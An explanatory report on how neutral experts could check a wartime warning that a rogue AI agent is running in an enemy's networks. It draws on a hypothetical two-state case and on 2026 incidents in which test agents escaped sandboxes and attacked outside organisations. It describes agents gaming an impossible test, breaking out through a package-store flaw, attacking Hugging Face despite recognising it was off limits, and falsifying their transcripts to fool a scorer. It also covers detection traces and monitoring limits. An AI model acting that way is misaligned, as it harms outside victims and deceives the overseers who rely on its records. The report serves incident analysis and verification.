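# Neutral technical verification of a rogue AI warning between states at war

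## A warning from the enemy, and the neutral body asked to check it

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that works through a task on computers with little step-by-step instruction from people. Companies, states and criminals run such agents, and some agents have done things that nobody allowed. If that happened inside a country at war, the enemy might notice first. The enemy would have a good reason to warn the country, because an AI that spreads through computer networks could reach the enemy's networks too. But a false warning could be just as useful to the enemy, because the country might shut down its own data centres in response and the enemy would not have to attack them.

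One possible solution is neutral technical verification, in which experts from outside the war examine the warning and tell the threatened country whether the evidence supports it. No two states are known to have been in this position, so planners have to reason from similar cases, such as break-ins by AI agents in peacetime and inquiries by neutral experts in earlier wars.

The warning state is the belligerent that reports the AI. The addressee is the enemy state that supposedly has the AI running in its networks and would have to shut it down. The neutral body is a group of experts that belongs to neither side and judges the warning. A statement from this body that the warning is well founded is called an endorsement. The addressee has good reason to be suspicious from the start, because the law of war permits many deceptions of an enemy (ruses) and forbids only some. Perfidy, one of the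 forbidden kinds, is the abuse of an enemy's trust in a protection that the law grants.

### The case of Westria and Aldany

In a hypothetical case, two states, Westria and Aldany, are in the fifth week of a war. Westria tells Aldany, through a neutral state's embassy, that an AI agent is running in two data centres in the Aldanian port of Carrow, that nobody in Aldany controls it any longer, and that it is copying itself to other machines. Westria asks Aldany to cut the power for 48 hours to both buildings, which also house the computers that schedule Aldany's military trains.

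Westria attaches the logs of three break-ins at its own electricity companies, and traffic records that it attributes to an internet provider in a third country. It does not explain how it identified the buildings it names. Aldany's general staff thinks Westria wants the trains to stop. After some hours, both governments agree that six specialists from countries outside the war will examine the material and report within a day. The six may not enter Aldany's networks, and they do not have the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run and study it. They have only outside evidence, which anyone can obtain without access to the networks or the weights. The inside evidence (the operator's logs, the agent's recorded reasoning, the weights and staff testimony) stays in Aldany.

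### What "rogue" and "loss of control" mean

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of everyone entitled to direct it, including the state or company that runs it, whether or not it has goals of its own. Some of the public argument about the term does treat the system's goals as relevant. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The press took up the phrase "rogue AI", as in the Associated Press story *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026). Sceptics objected that the agents were still pursuing tasks that people had set, a point that *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports alongside the alarm. The sceptics are right about the agents' goals, but an agent that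 breaks into a stranger's servers to complete an assigned task has still escaped its owner's control, and it causes the same problem for the owner of the servers as an agent with goals of its own.

A rogue AI creates a loss of control for its operator, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines as a state in which a system departs so far from its authorised constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, limit or reverse the unwanted results. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a stricter definition, counting only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The case Westria warns of might not meet the stricter definition, since Westria believes that cutting power to two buildings for two days would end it. The institute's definition suits a wartime warning better because it depends on what the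 operator can do, without assuming how severe the results will be.

The phrase "loss of control" could be misread in a message between enemies. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, surveyed the definitions in use and found no shared one. They warn that this encourages false alarms over events that fall well short of loss of control. They also found that in defence documents the phrase can mean that an adversary has seized a weapon, or that someone has lost or stolen information. An Aldanian officer who read it in that older sense would take Westria's message as a boast that Westria had captured an Aldanian system. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, report that there is also no agreed point at which such an event calls for emergency measures. Even a panel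 that was sure of its facts would have no standard to cite for whether the event was serious enough to justify a shutdown.

### How the warning state could have found out

Westria might have learned of the AI by being attacked. Its electricity companies would then hold logs of what the intruder did, copies of any code it left behind, and the addresses from which it connected. Such logs reliably identify only the last machine the intruder connected through. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* gives the example of an attack on a military computer in San Francisco that seems to come from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas but is carried out by a man in Greece. Investigators have to trace the attack back one machine at a time, and each step requires access to a computer that somebody else owns. The Carrow addresses in Westria's logs could belong to the machine running the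 AI or to one it was only connecting through.

A second route is through third countries, where internet providers, cloud companies and other victims may have recorded the same traffic. Lin mentions a useful variant, in which an institution that monitors its own network can prove that it was not the source of an attack that appeared to come from it. The great advantage of these records is that the panel can request them directly from the provider, without the evidence passing through Westria.

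Westria may also have been spying inside Aldany's networks already when the trouble began. States plant monitoring tools in an adversary's systems in advance, and according to Lin such tools reportedly helped the United States attribute the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea. This would explain how Westria can name two buildings. But it is also the source Westria would least want to reveal, because Aldany would find and close the way in. Revealing it would also raise the suspicion that Westria put the AI in Carrow itself, since a spy with enough access to watch the AI might have had enough to plant it.

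### Five explanations for the same evidence

The panel has to tell a rogue AI apart from four other things that could lie behind Westria's file.

Aldany may be running the agents on purpose, since it is at war with Westria and Westrian electricity companies are an obvious target. If so, Westria has either mistaken an attack for an accident or is describing it as one in the hope that Aldany will call it off. Endorsing the warning would then give Aldany an excuse for a deliberate attack.

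A third party may be using AI, perhaps from rented or hijacked machines in Carrow. Outsiders have done serious damage this way before. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who used commercial models to compromise several Mexican government bodies. The paper also describes an intermediate case, in which an agent with an innocent task reads a hostile instruction planted on a web page and starts sending out data. Its owner has lost control of it to somebody else.

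The intruder may not be an AI. Ordinary malware spreads by itself, and skilled people with good scripts work fast, so speed and stamina are poor evidence of AI. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect uncontrolled AI from open sources, rates continuous activity at an inhuman pace as a low-value sign because it is easy to mimic.

Westria may also have fabricated the file. AI has made this easier. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that an attacker could have an AI write scripts in the style of a known hacking group. Fabrication does not quite prove that the warning is false, though. A state that knows the truth from a spy might forge logs to avoid naming the spy. If the panel then catches the forgery, a true warning will be dismissed.

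### Four claims packed into one

"A rogue AI is running in your networks" contains four claims: an AI is acting; no human is directing it; the state, company or person that runs it did not authorise its actions; and it is in the recipient's networks. The explanations differ in which of these claims would be true.

| Explanation | An AI is acting | No human is directing it | Its owner did not authorise it | It is in Aldany's networks |
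|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | True | True | True | True |
| Agents Aldany runs on purpose | True | Often true for hours at a time | False | True |
| Third party using AI | True | Often true for hours at a time | False, unless the third party hijacked someone else's agent | Possible |
| Ordinary malware or human operators | False | True of some malware, false of people | Does not arise | Possible |
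| Fabricated evidence | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) already splits a cyber accusation into whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and states that a finding on one does not settle the others. But the scheme is meant to assign blame, and its first level requires that the system was under a state's effective control, which a state issuing a rogue AI warning denies. Lin notes a similar limit in ordinary attribution work, which usually begins after investigators have decided that there was foul play and leaves accidents aside. Westria claims that there is no culprit, but the specialists on the panel will have spent their careers looking for one.

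The table also shows why verification is difficult. A rogue AI and an agent that Aldany runs on purpose can match in three of the four columns, since both are AI, work unattended and are located in Carrow. Authorisation is the only column in which they must differ, and it leaves the least external evidence. It depends on what somebody in Aldany ordered, permitted or forbade, and the packets that reach a Westrian power company are the same whether or not an officer approved them.

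Chocron and colleagues explain why outside evidence is incomplete even in peacetime. The victim sees the harmful actions, while the company that hosts the model sees the requests sent to it and the account behind them. Neither can connect the actions to the account alone, and in the Hugging Face case the source became clear only when the victim's findings were combined with OpenAI's. They propose planting distinctive content where the agent will read it and then having the hosting company search its logs for that content. This would identify the account for the panel, but not what the account holder had permitted. The method also fails if Aldany runs the model on its own machines, as a country at war well might, because then there is no outside company to ask.

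Sometimes the owner does not know either. OpenAI describes its agents' actions as unintended, yet its on-call staff had seen warning signs in late June, advised that the test need not stop, and linked the agents to the break-in only on 20 July. Authorisation can also be partial, as when a commander approves a task without considering how it will be done. Aldany might therefore need time to find out whether the agents in Carrow were its own and whether they were still acting within their orders. It might then prefer to lie, since admitting that it lost control of a weapon during a war would be embarrassing, and a deliberate attack may be illegal.

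### How far one piece of evidence should move Aldany

Evidence that fits a warning may fit the alternatives equally well, so what counts is the comparison. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the warning is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | warning true) ÷ P(evidence | warning false)

The likelihood ratio is easiest to use with odds. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

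Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that Aldany's general staff gives the warning a 5% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19. The panel then obtains records directly from the third-country provider that show agent-like traffic leaving the Carrow buildings. If the chance of finding such records is 80% when the warning is true and 20% when it is false, the finding multiplies the odds by 4. They become 4 to 19, and the probability rises to about 17%. That is a real change but probably not enough to stop the trains. Three such findings would bring the odds to 64 to 19, or 77%, but only if they were independent of one another. Three documents from Westria's own files would not be independent, since one forger could have made them all.

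The 20% combines several explanations that all count as "false". If we consider only two of them, 1,000 warnings like this one might include 50 in which the AI really is rogue, 190 in which Aldany is running the agents on purpose, and 760 in which Westria made the story up. If the provider's records turn up in 80% of the first two groups and 5% of the third, they appear in 40 cases of a rogue AI, 152 of deliberate agents and 38 of fabrication. The AI is rogue in 40 of those 230 cases, which is again 17%. The records make fabrication much less likely, and most of the remaining doubt is about whether Aldany is running the agents itself. The panel cannot remove that doubt, but Aldany can try by asking its own commanders. If it establishes that nobody authorised agents in Carrow, the 152 cases drop out and the warning is true in 40 of the remaining 78, or 51%, with no change in the records.

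So the panel and the addressee each have part of the answer, and the panel's part may be useful even if the panel never learns who authorised what. How useful it is depends on what neutral experts can confirm about the four claims from outside evidence alone, in the hours available during a war. It also depends on whether anything they confirm would convince Aldany enough to switch anything off.

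## What outsiders could tell from the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The best evidence on what outsiders can confirm comes from the break-in at Hugging Face, because Hugging Face, a team of independent investigators and OpenAI, whose agents broke in, have all published accounts. Conditions were much easier than in a war, since the two companies were on good terms and neither suspected the other of a trick. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the break-in would have caused an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. Whatever the two companies found hard to establish would probably be harder for Westria, Aldany and the panel.

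### How the agents reached Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to break into a piece of software through a known flaw. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package store called Artifactory. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who later studied the incident from inside OpenAI, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the trouble began with impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents given one of these looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in the package store, and that a flaw in the store's software let them reach the internet.

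Once online, the agents took over an unsecured program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. They used it to attack Hugging Face, looking for material about the test. By OpenAI's count, they ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and they copied four private code repositories.

### Who knew what, and when

| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
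|---|---|---|
| 27 June | – | An alert leads staff to agents scanning the research network; they let the test go on |
| 5 to 7 July | – | Staff find unauthorised administrator-level changes in the package store, rebuild it and restart the tests |
| 9 to 13 July | Agents attack and, on the 11th, get in; staff shut them out on the 13th | Unaware of the attack |
| 16 July | Announces an intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin | – |
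| 17 July | Receives an enquiry from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | – | A new alert about its own network leads staff to stop the tests; nobody sees a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Recognises credentials that OpenAI has found | Learns that its agents were probably the intruder |
| 21 July | – | Announces that its models were responsible |

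Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts the first enquiry to Hugging Face on 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

On either date, the two companies were in contact about the break-in several days before anyone realised it concerned them both. They made the connection almost by accident. OpenAI's staff were investigating the alert of 19 July when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own intruder. This alone was not conclusive, because agents had picked up some Hugging Face credentials from public web pages, where anyone could have found them. But Hugging Face also reported finding the address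 of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account in its investigation. Two unrelated intruders are very unlikely to have left all three traces.

In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the attack on OpenAI's own network, but OpenAI learned of its part in the Hugging Face break-in by talking to Hugging Face. After the August report came out, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. A neutral body that had only the July announcement would have overestimated how well OpenAI could see what its agents were doing.

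### What Hugging Face worked out without OpenAI

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the company shut the intruder out, attributed the whole break-in to an autonomous agent system. The company described many thousands of actions across a swarm of short-lived computing environments, with control channels that moved between public web services. It thought the system was built on software for AI security research, which was a good guess. It could not tell which model was involved, but suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into misbehaving or a freely downloadable one without restrictions.

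Both suggestions were wrong. The main model was an unreleased prototype that OpenAI, its developer, was running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face could hardly have guessed this, because nobody outside OpenAI had seen the model. The panel examining Westria's file could easily face the same difficulty, since a state at war may well use models it has never shown to anyone.

Hugging Face first put the record of the attack at more than 17,000 events. Its technical timeline of 27 July, which Schneier quotes at length, lists about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds over four and a half days. The most useful evidence was the agents' own logs, which were on a third party's machine. According to the timeline, Hugging Face recovered them from the hijacked program at Modal while fighting the intrusion, then matched them against the logs of its own platform.

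A wartime panel could ask a cloud provider in a neutral country for the same kind of material, as long as the provider had kept it. If Westria had collected the material during a counter-attack, as Hugging Face did, the panel would again have to rely on evidence that Westria had handled.

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the logs in hours, a job it would normally have expected to take days. It first tried commercial models, which refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from being sent outside the company. Six specialists with a day to report would need a model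 like this ready before they started, because commercial models might refuse the work and neither belligerent is likely to let them send its logs to a foreign company.

The intruder's pace is weak evidence that it was an AI because, as Bollinger and colleagues noted, a script can imitate it. The way the intruder recovered from setbacks is better evidence. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian reposts the company's explanation that each short-lived environment started from scratch, yet the agent rebuilt its tools, restored its channels and went back to earlier leads. Ordinary malware does not usually improvise like that. A human team could, and Hugging Face concedes that a capable person might have found the same flaws, but a team working by hand would struggle to try so many paths in so little time.

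Hugging Face's account had other errors and gaps. The company referred to "the agent", while Wijk and colleagues later counted about 700 agents in the attack. It also believed, even after OpenAI had contributed to its timeline, that the aim was to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, the program that marks the test. About 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, but the labels were consistent with the agents' messages, which showed that many agents already believed their task had no legitimate solution and wanted to know how to fool the marking.

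Such a mistake about motive did little harm in this case, but it could do a great deal of harm in a war if a Westrian electricity company thought an agent searching for an irrelevant file was preparing to cause a blackout.

### Whether Hugging Face could have known that nobody ordered the attack

A few clues did point to an AI developer testing its own models. The only customer content the intruder opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that every potentially destructive command to the company's cloud services included a setting that simulates the action without performing it. Some agents had also contacted Hugging Face directly from an OpenAI server, and Wijk and colleagues found that Hugging Face had rejected them as bots. With more time,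 an investigator might have connected these clues and called OpenAI.

But none of the clues indicates whether OpenAI had approved the intrusion, because a manager could have told the agents to break into Hugging Face for test data without damaging anything.

The evidence on that point came from the agents' transcripts. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw in its target, and many agents recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. This is very strong evidence that an agent had exceeded its orders, and investigators could not have found it in Hugging Face's logs.

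OpenAI's admission is better evidence that its models carried out the attack than that nobody authorised it. The company had little to gain by announcing that its models were responsible, so that claim was easy to believe. But it was in OpenAI's interest to say that the models acted on their own, and a company that had ordered the attack would have said so too. If Aldany's government admitted that the agents in Carrow were its own, any claim that it had not authorised their actions would have the same weakness.

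Outsiders might also have mistaken the agents' organization for a human chain of command. On the message board in the package store, one agent sent hundreds of assignments, some to agents that then recruited others. The agents adopted rules about who owned a piece of work and who could veto it, and on 13 July some began to sign important messages cryptographically after a case of mistaken identity. An intelligence service that intercepted these messages would find orders, deadlines and signed approvals, and might reasonably conclude that human officers were in charge.

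The end of the attack would have been just as misleading. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including every important coordinator the investigators had identified. To an outside observer, this would have looked like a commander calling off an operation. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut the agents down, but they could not say why, even with access to the transcripts.

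### Why a sincere denial proves little

OpenAI's agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but OpenAI did not link the intrusion to its agents until 20 July. If Hugging Face had asked on 17 July whether the intruder was OpenAI's, OpenAI could have said no in good faith. Its staff had known for weeks that agents were misbehaving inside the research network, but they did not know that any had attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

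A denial would barely change the panel's odds, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an operator with a rogue AI denies involvement 90% of the time in the first days, usually because it has not noticed. An operator behind a deliberate attack falsely denies involvement 95% of the time, and an operator with no agents involved truthfully denies it 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a denial is then 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, for a rogue AI against a deliberate attack, and 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91, for a rogue AI against no involvement.

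A denial is stronger evidence after the operator has searched for something specific. OpenAI found the link within a day of the alert on 19 July, once its staff had a stolen credential to ask about. Suppose such a search would uncover a rogue AI 80% of the time, and the operator reports the result honestly. Only 20% of operators with a rogue AI would then still deny it, so the likelihood ratio of a rogue AI to no involvement would fall to about 0.2. Westria would therefore do better to give Aldany an account name or a credential to look for than to ask whether the agents are Aldany's. The search would not help the panel if Aldany lied about the result, but it could help Aldany's general staff, who need to know the truth whatever they tell the enemy.

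Silence after an attack is not reassuring either. Hugging Face saw the intruder disappear on 13 July, but agents inside OpenAI went on attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator control of a cluster of machines on 19 July. An electricity company in Westria that had driven agents out of its systems could not tell from its logs whether they were still running in Carrow.

### What investigators found once they were inside

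OpenAI invited in two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and a copy of the agents' main message board, which about 1,200 agents had used and which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them roughly $400,000 of free access to its models for the analysis.

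The original plan was for two days, but more visits followed, and their history suggests that such a question may be hard to settle quickly. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators tested this selection by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the authors of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the selection contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

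OpenAI then ran a simple search for any agent that used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a probable author. They now believe the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though some transcripts have gaps.

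This way of testing a host's disclosures would suit a neutral panel. It needs two records of the same events, and it reveals even innocent omissions. Its weakness here is that OpenAI held both records, so a dishonest host could have removed the same agents from each. The victim's logs would be a better check because the operator cannot edit them. If Aldany handed over transcripts from Carrow, the panel could check them for the break-ins that the Westrian companies had recorded, and any missing break-ins would suggest that Aldany was withholding something.

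Other limits came from the terms of access. OpenAI restricted the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later, the period that Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covers. The date restriction excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators' remit also did not include judging how well OpenAI had responded, or whether the same agents had attacked anyone else for other reasons. They could not run the main model themselves because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

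OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also acknowledge that some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. A neutral panel that hoped for access to Aldany would feel the same pressure, probably more strongly.

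The investigators' most awkward limit was their dependence on AI. Three people could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to take the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which made malicious acts sound innocent. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed. The obvious remedy is to have unrelated models read the same transcripts and compare the results, but a state at war would have to agree to let those models see its files.

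### Records that the agents had falsified

Many agents wanted to alter the record of what they had done because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a solution reached by cheating. After researching the problem together, some partly succeeded, and their transcripts showed one command or result when something else had happened. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of the total. They found no case in which an agent had rewritten an earlier part of its transcript, though many had wanted to.

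All the falsified passages the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool an automated marking system, and there is little sign that they were thinking about human investigators. Their preparations for this also remained visible in the transcripts. So the falsification casts little doubt on the overall account of the attack, which also fits the messages on the board and the logs that Hugging Face recovered.

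It matters more as a precedent, because the logs contained false entries that their owner had not put there, even though the owner was cooperating and apparently honest. Investigators usually worry that a log's owner has edited it, and they relax once they trust the owner. In this case they realised the entries were false only on their third visit, after their first search for deception had missed them. They also point out that very successful tampering might leave nothing to find, although they would then have expected to see some attempts of middling quality, and they saw none.

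The message board is open to similar doubt, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way but cannot rule it out. So in Aldany's case, even inside evidence from an honest officer would need to be checked against records that the agents could not have reached.

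### The four claims, from outside and inside

The evidence on the four claims in a rogue AI warning divides as follows, with OpenAI in the place of the addressee.

| Claim | Outside evidence | Inside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An AI is acting | Strong by 16 July, though the model and the number of agents were unknown | Two models, with the unreleased prototype behind about 95% of the agents |
| No human is directing it | Probable for the individual steps; nothing on who had set the goal | Staff had set the test tasks; agents planned the attack and gave one another assignments |
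| Its owner did not authorise it | Nothing that could separate an accident from an order | Instructions that ruled the attack out, and agents' reasoning that acknowledged this |
| It is in the named networks | An OpenAI address and a storage account, which nobody had connected with OpenAI's agents before 20 July | Files from the agents' storage account, which matched Hugging Face's records |

The location row is the most encouraging one for a panel without access to Aldany. Hugging Face's investigation found pointers to OpenAI but had nobody who could recognise them. Specialists who knew which addresses belonged to the Carrow data centres might recognise such pointers quickly, though they would still have to rule out a relay. An investigator who traced the intrusion only as far as the agents' base would have blamed a Modal customer whose only fault was leaving a program unsecured. Forlini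 reports that Hugging Face revised its timeline to make clear that the agents had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure.

### A government institute that noticed first

In a second incident that summer, the operator itself raised the alarm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents on cybersecurity challenges with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes in *Incident Report*, the activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, and the attempts failed, with no known harm.

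The institute noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems on 28 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that it then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that the institute saw signs of possibly deceptive behaviour and had not expected such severity.

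The operator here was part of a government, which in that respect makes this incident closer to the wartime case than the Hugging Face intrusion was. For about three days its AI agents attacked outsiders without permission, apparently without the knowledge of the staff responsible. A foreign organisation that traced the traffic to the institute then would have had some reason to suspect a British intelligence operation. The models came from two American companies, so the developers would have been the wrong parties to ask whether the activity was authorised.

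AISI probably noticed its incident before the targets did because it caught data leaving its systems. Hugging Face probably noticed before OpenAI because OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all concerned trouble inside its own network, while the attack went out through a package store and a stranger's machine. The attempts in the AISI case also failed, so their targets may have had little to notice. Two incidents are too few to show how often a victim would be the first to know, and any that both sides missed would not be in the record. But the Hugging Face case makes one part of Westria's story believable, which is that an enemy under attack by an AI can know about it before the state running the AI does.

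## Traces a rogue AI leaves in public and third-party records

The six specialists examining Westria's warning would want to check Westria's logs against records that neither warring state keeps. Internet companies, cloud providers, banks and satellite operators hold such records, and some of the records are public.

Bollinger and colleagues studied what open sources could reveal about an AI outside human control. Over twelve weeks they reviewed the literature on open-source investigation, cyber threats, AI safety and technology governance, and interviewed 14 specialists on condition of anonymity. They published in June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and had no confirmed case to test their ideas on. Their ratings are therefore informed opinion, sometimes from very few people. The chapter on network and hosting traces draws on four interviews, and the chapter on behaviour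 on three.

The paper considers two scenarios. In one, a power-seeking agent escapes its developer, acquires computing power and money, and copies itself. In the other, called institutional compromise, an organisation gives an agent legitimate access to important systems and the agent oversteps its role. The paper's example is a defence ministry's supply system that reroutes deliveries according to its own assessment of the threats, until front-line units run short.

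Westria is warning about the first scenario, but an AI in a military data centre might well begin in the second. As long as it stayed inside systems it had permission to use, almost nothing would be visible from abroad. Traces would appear once it tried to access machines elsewhere, so the panel would probably learn little from outside evidence about how the trouble started.

### Twelve traces and how easy they are to find

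Bollinger and colleagues rate each trace for feasibility, meaning how easily an analyst could find it, and for how much it would reveal.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value if found |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations published by users in which an AI disobeys or manipulates | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the goal requires | High | High |
| Traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
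| Plausible explanations that hide what the AI is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other machines | Low; high with a regulator's access | High |
| Purchasing records, budgets and filings that show an institution drifting from its aims | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code libraries, including leaked access keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
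| Security records of software suppliers | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in setting up infrastructure, such as favoured domain names | Medium | Medium |
| Odd chains of decisions, such as one actor carrying out a whole attack alone | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low |

A war would change these ratings. The trace at the top of the table depends on people sharing their conversations with AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour in more than 183,000 such conversations. Aldanian officers will not post their sessions with a military system, and governments tend to stop publishing defence purchases and budgets during a war. The traces that depend on recognising an AI from its text or behaviour would be less affected, since the victims hold that evidence.

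Westria alleges that there are copies of the AI on other machines. Bollinger and colleagues list this trace among three priorities that need no help from AI developers or security services, but they also rate it as hard to find without a regulator's access. It is safer for the panel to assume that the copies will be hard to find, because cloud companies keep most of the relevant logs private.

They conclude that open-source methods alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, partly because an analyst watching the whole internet has to pick out one agent from a huge amount of legitimate automated traffic. The panel's job would be easier because Westria's file would give it specific addresses and times to check, but it would still need private records for the most revealing evidence.

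### Domain names, certificates and addresses

The domain name system turns a name, such as a website's, into the numeric address of a computer. Several companies archive the results, so an investigator can look up which address a name pointed to on a past date. Certificate logs are public lists of the digital certificates that websites use for encrypted connections, and they show when each was issued. Hosting data, much of it public, shows which organisation holds a block of addresses and which company runs the servers there. Bollinger and colleagues suggest combining these records to find an AI that is making unexpected connections or copying itself.

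The panel could get most of this within hours, even during a war. Copies exist outside both countries, where neither belligerent could easily change them afterward. Suppose Westria's logs showed the intruder contacting a server under a certain domain name. The panel could look up when that name first appeared and whether it had ever pointed to Carrow. If it first appeared a week after the break-in, the panel would have good reason to suspect forgery.

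A match would prove less, because whoever registers a domain name can point it at any IP address, including somebody else's, and a certificate usually shows only that its holder controlled the name. The records could expose a careless forgery but not show what was running in the building. They would also have revealed little in the Hugging Face case, where the agents communicated through public web services that many other people were using.

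Public code libraries have a similar limitation, as an incident at Anthropic shows. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which its Claude models had reached the open internet, breaking into the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April, about three months before the review. In one case Claude opened an account with PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and published a package that was available for about an hour and ran on fifteen computers belonging to strangers.

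Anyone investigating those computers could have found the package and the account behind it. But criminals plant harmful packages too, and a library's ordinary records would not have shown that an AI had planted this one without permission. Anthropic learned that from its own test records.

### Traffic to companies that run models

An AI agent often runs on one computer while its model runs on another. The agent sends a description of its situation to a company that hosts the model and receives the next step in reply, so a long task produces many connections. One specialist interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues called watching this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The specialist reasoned that the most capable models need at least eight to sixteen specialised chips, and some designs need 72 or more, so most agents must rely on a few providers.

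The model company's own logs would be the best record. An internet provider that carries the traffic sees only encrypted packets, but their size, direction and timing can reveal which model is in use. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models and gave a classifier only these features. It identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. In a separate test with teams of agents, it identified which of ten kinds of task the agents were doing, with up to 90.7% accuracy.

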